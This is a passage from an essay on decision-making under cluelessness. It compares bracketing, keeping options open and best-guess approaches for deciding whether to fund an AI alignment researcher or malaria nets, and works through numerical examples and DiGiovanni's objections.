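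Bracketing is meant to preserve the common-sense idea that uncertain effects shouldn't override clear ones. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al., 2025) develops two versions. In the bottom-up version, the decision-maker asks which option is better for each beneficiary, sets aside everyone for whom there is no answer, and adds up the effects on the rest. In the top-down version, the decision-maker looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries whose combined benefit can be judged.

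Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can disagree. Suppose a project will either help Anna by 5 units and harm Ben by 3, or help Ben by 5 and harm Anna by 3, and nobody can say which is more likely. It will also certainly harm Carla by 1. Bottom-up bracketing leaves out Anna and Ben, so only Carla's loss counts, and the verdict is against the project. Top-down bracketing includes all three people and favours the project, because their combined benefit is 5 − 3 − 1 = +1 in either case.

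Bottom-up bracketing can thus reject an option that is certain to produce the better total. Impartial Partially (2026) nonetheless defends it in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* as a response centred on individual people. Both versions of bracketing can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues argue that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices stops anyone from exploiting these circular rankings.

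They conclude that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits. A funder choosing between an alignment researcher and malaria nets would set aside the distant-future effects of both, which leaves the children protected by the nets as a clear gain.

An AI catastrophe within 20 years would kill most people alive today, so alignment research could help or harm them as well as their descendants. If a researcher might either raise or lower the chance of that catastrophe, and nobody can weigh the two possibilities, bottom-up bracketing sets aside the effects on both groups. The remaining effects are mostly the researcher's salary and the satisfaction of the work. Someone who thinks the effect on the next 20 years is clearly positive could bracket only the later effects and still hire the researcher.

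For anyone who cares about the long-run future, bracketing may leave out nearly everything at stake. DiGiovanni, who helped develop the theory, has objected that there seems to be no principled way to decide which effects to group together before setting some aside.

### Keep options open

When crucial considerations may still be missing, Bostrom suggests avoiding hasty, irreversible acts, looking for the missing considerations, and improving civilisation's ability to think about such questions. A funder could follow this advice by saving the money, paying for research on the sign, or offering short grants.

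Waiting is worthwhile only if the funder has a large enough chance of learning whether the researcher would help. Suppose a researcher has an even chance of being worth +6 or −4, so hiring now is worth +1 on average. If the funder waits a year, a quarter of the value is lost, good or bad. If the funder learns the truth in that year, they hire only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 4.5, or 2.25. If they learn nothing, hiring is worth 0.75. Waiting is better when the chance of learning the truth is above one in six.

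Within a year, the funder may well learn something narrow, such as whether this person's work mainly improves products, though probably nobody will learn the total effect of alignment research. This makes a one-year grant with a review more attractive than saving the money, because much of the evidence comes from the researcher's own work. The approach also calls for care about publication, because ending the salary at the review would not take back a discovery already published.

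The calculation used single probabilities, however, so it can't persuade anyone who rejects them. DiGiovanni doubts that caution is exempt from his argument. A funder who saves money for later might miss the one moment when it would have helped, and taking time to think might lead a funder to something worse. He imagines a person who reflects for years and finds a project that is certainly better than doing nothing. That project still might not be better than what the person would have done without reflecting.

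The same reasoning applies to the researcher in the first example. A small project that will certainly do 0.1 units of good is better than nothing, but it is neither better nor worse than hiring someone whose expected value runs from −1 to +2. Looking only for "robustly positive" projects therefore doesn't identify the best option, even on DiGiovanni's own rule.

### Refusing is also a choice

If the expected value of adding a researcher ranges from −1 to +2, the expected value of turning the same person away ranges from −2 to +1, so refusing is no safer. Refusing also has its own effects, because the applicant will do something else and the money will go elsewhere.

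DiGiovanni makes the same point about stopping other people's work. Suppose a campaign would persuade one alignment researcher to leave the field, and would certainly do 0.5 units of good by freeing up money. Its total effect would range from −1.5 to +1.5 units, so a critic who is clueless about alignment research can't justify such a campaign, even with the definite side benefit.

This reply removes the presumption against hiring, but an optimist who relies on it can no longer claim that hiring does good. It also applies to every large altruistic project, so someone who accepts it has no impartial reason to prefer alignment research to buying bednets or staying at home.

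Honesty, compassion and care for particular people can still guide a decision when its total consequences can't, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* described none of the public criticism of his argument as definitive, though there had been little of it when the competition opened. The lack of a definitive refutation is a reason to take the argument seriously, but it may only reflect how few people have tried.

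### The next applicant

Suppose someone asks a funder for a salary to work on alignment. The funder estimates that the person's impact would be between −1 and +2, with a best guess of +0.5, and could spend the money on malaria nets instead. Different views on whether the sign of that impact can be known lead to different decisions.

| The funder's view | What to do with the applicant | What it costs |
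|---|---|---|
| Use a best guess | Hire, if +0.5 is more than the money would achieve elsewhere | The decision may depend on an arbitrary number |
| Suspend judgement | Decide on grounds other than the impartial good | An impartial funder gets no guidance |
| Bracket the unclear effects | Probably refuse, and buy the nets | The funder may ignore most of what is at stake |
| Keep options open | Offer a short grant, with a review and care about publication | Good work may start late or end early |

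Funders who use best guesses have more work to do than the table suggests because, as DiGiovanni points out, they have no excuse for leaving strange and remote considerations out of their estimates. Funders who suspend judgement could still hire the applicant because they had promised to, or because they think people who build dangerous things have a duty to pay for making them safe.

The funder can also ask what the applicant plans to do. Without that information, an estimate averages over people who help, people who achieve nothing and a few who do harm. If the plan raises the low end of the range from −1 to +0.5 and leaves the high end at +2, a funder who uses ranges can approve it for the same reason as one who uses best guesses. DiGiovanni would reply that a plan describes only the effects somebody has thought of. If the unforeseen effects could add or subtract 3 units, the range becomes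 −2.5 to +5, and the funder still doesn't know the sign after reading the proposal.
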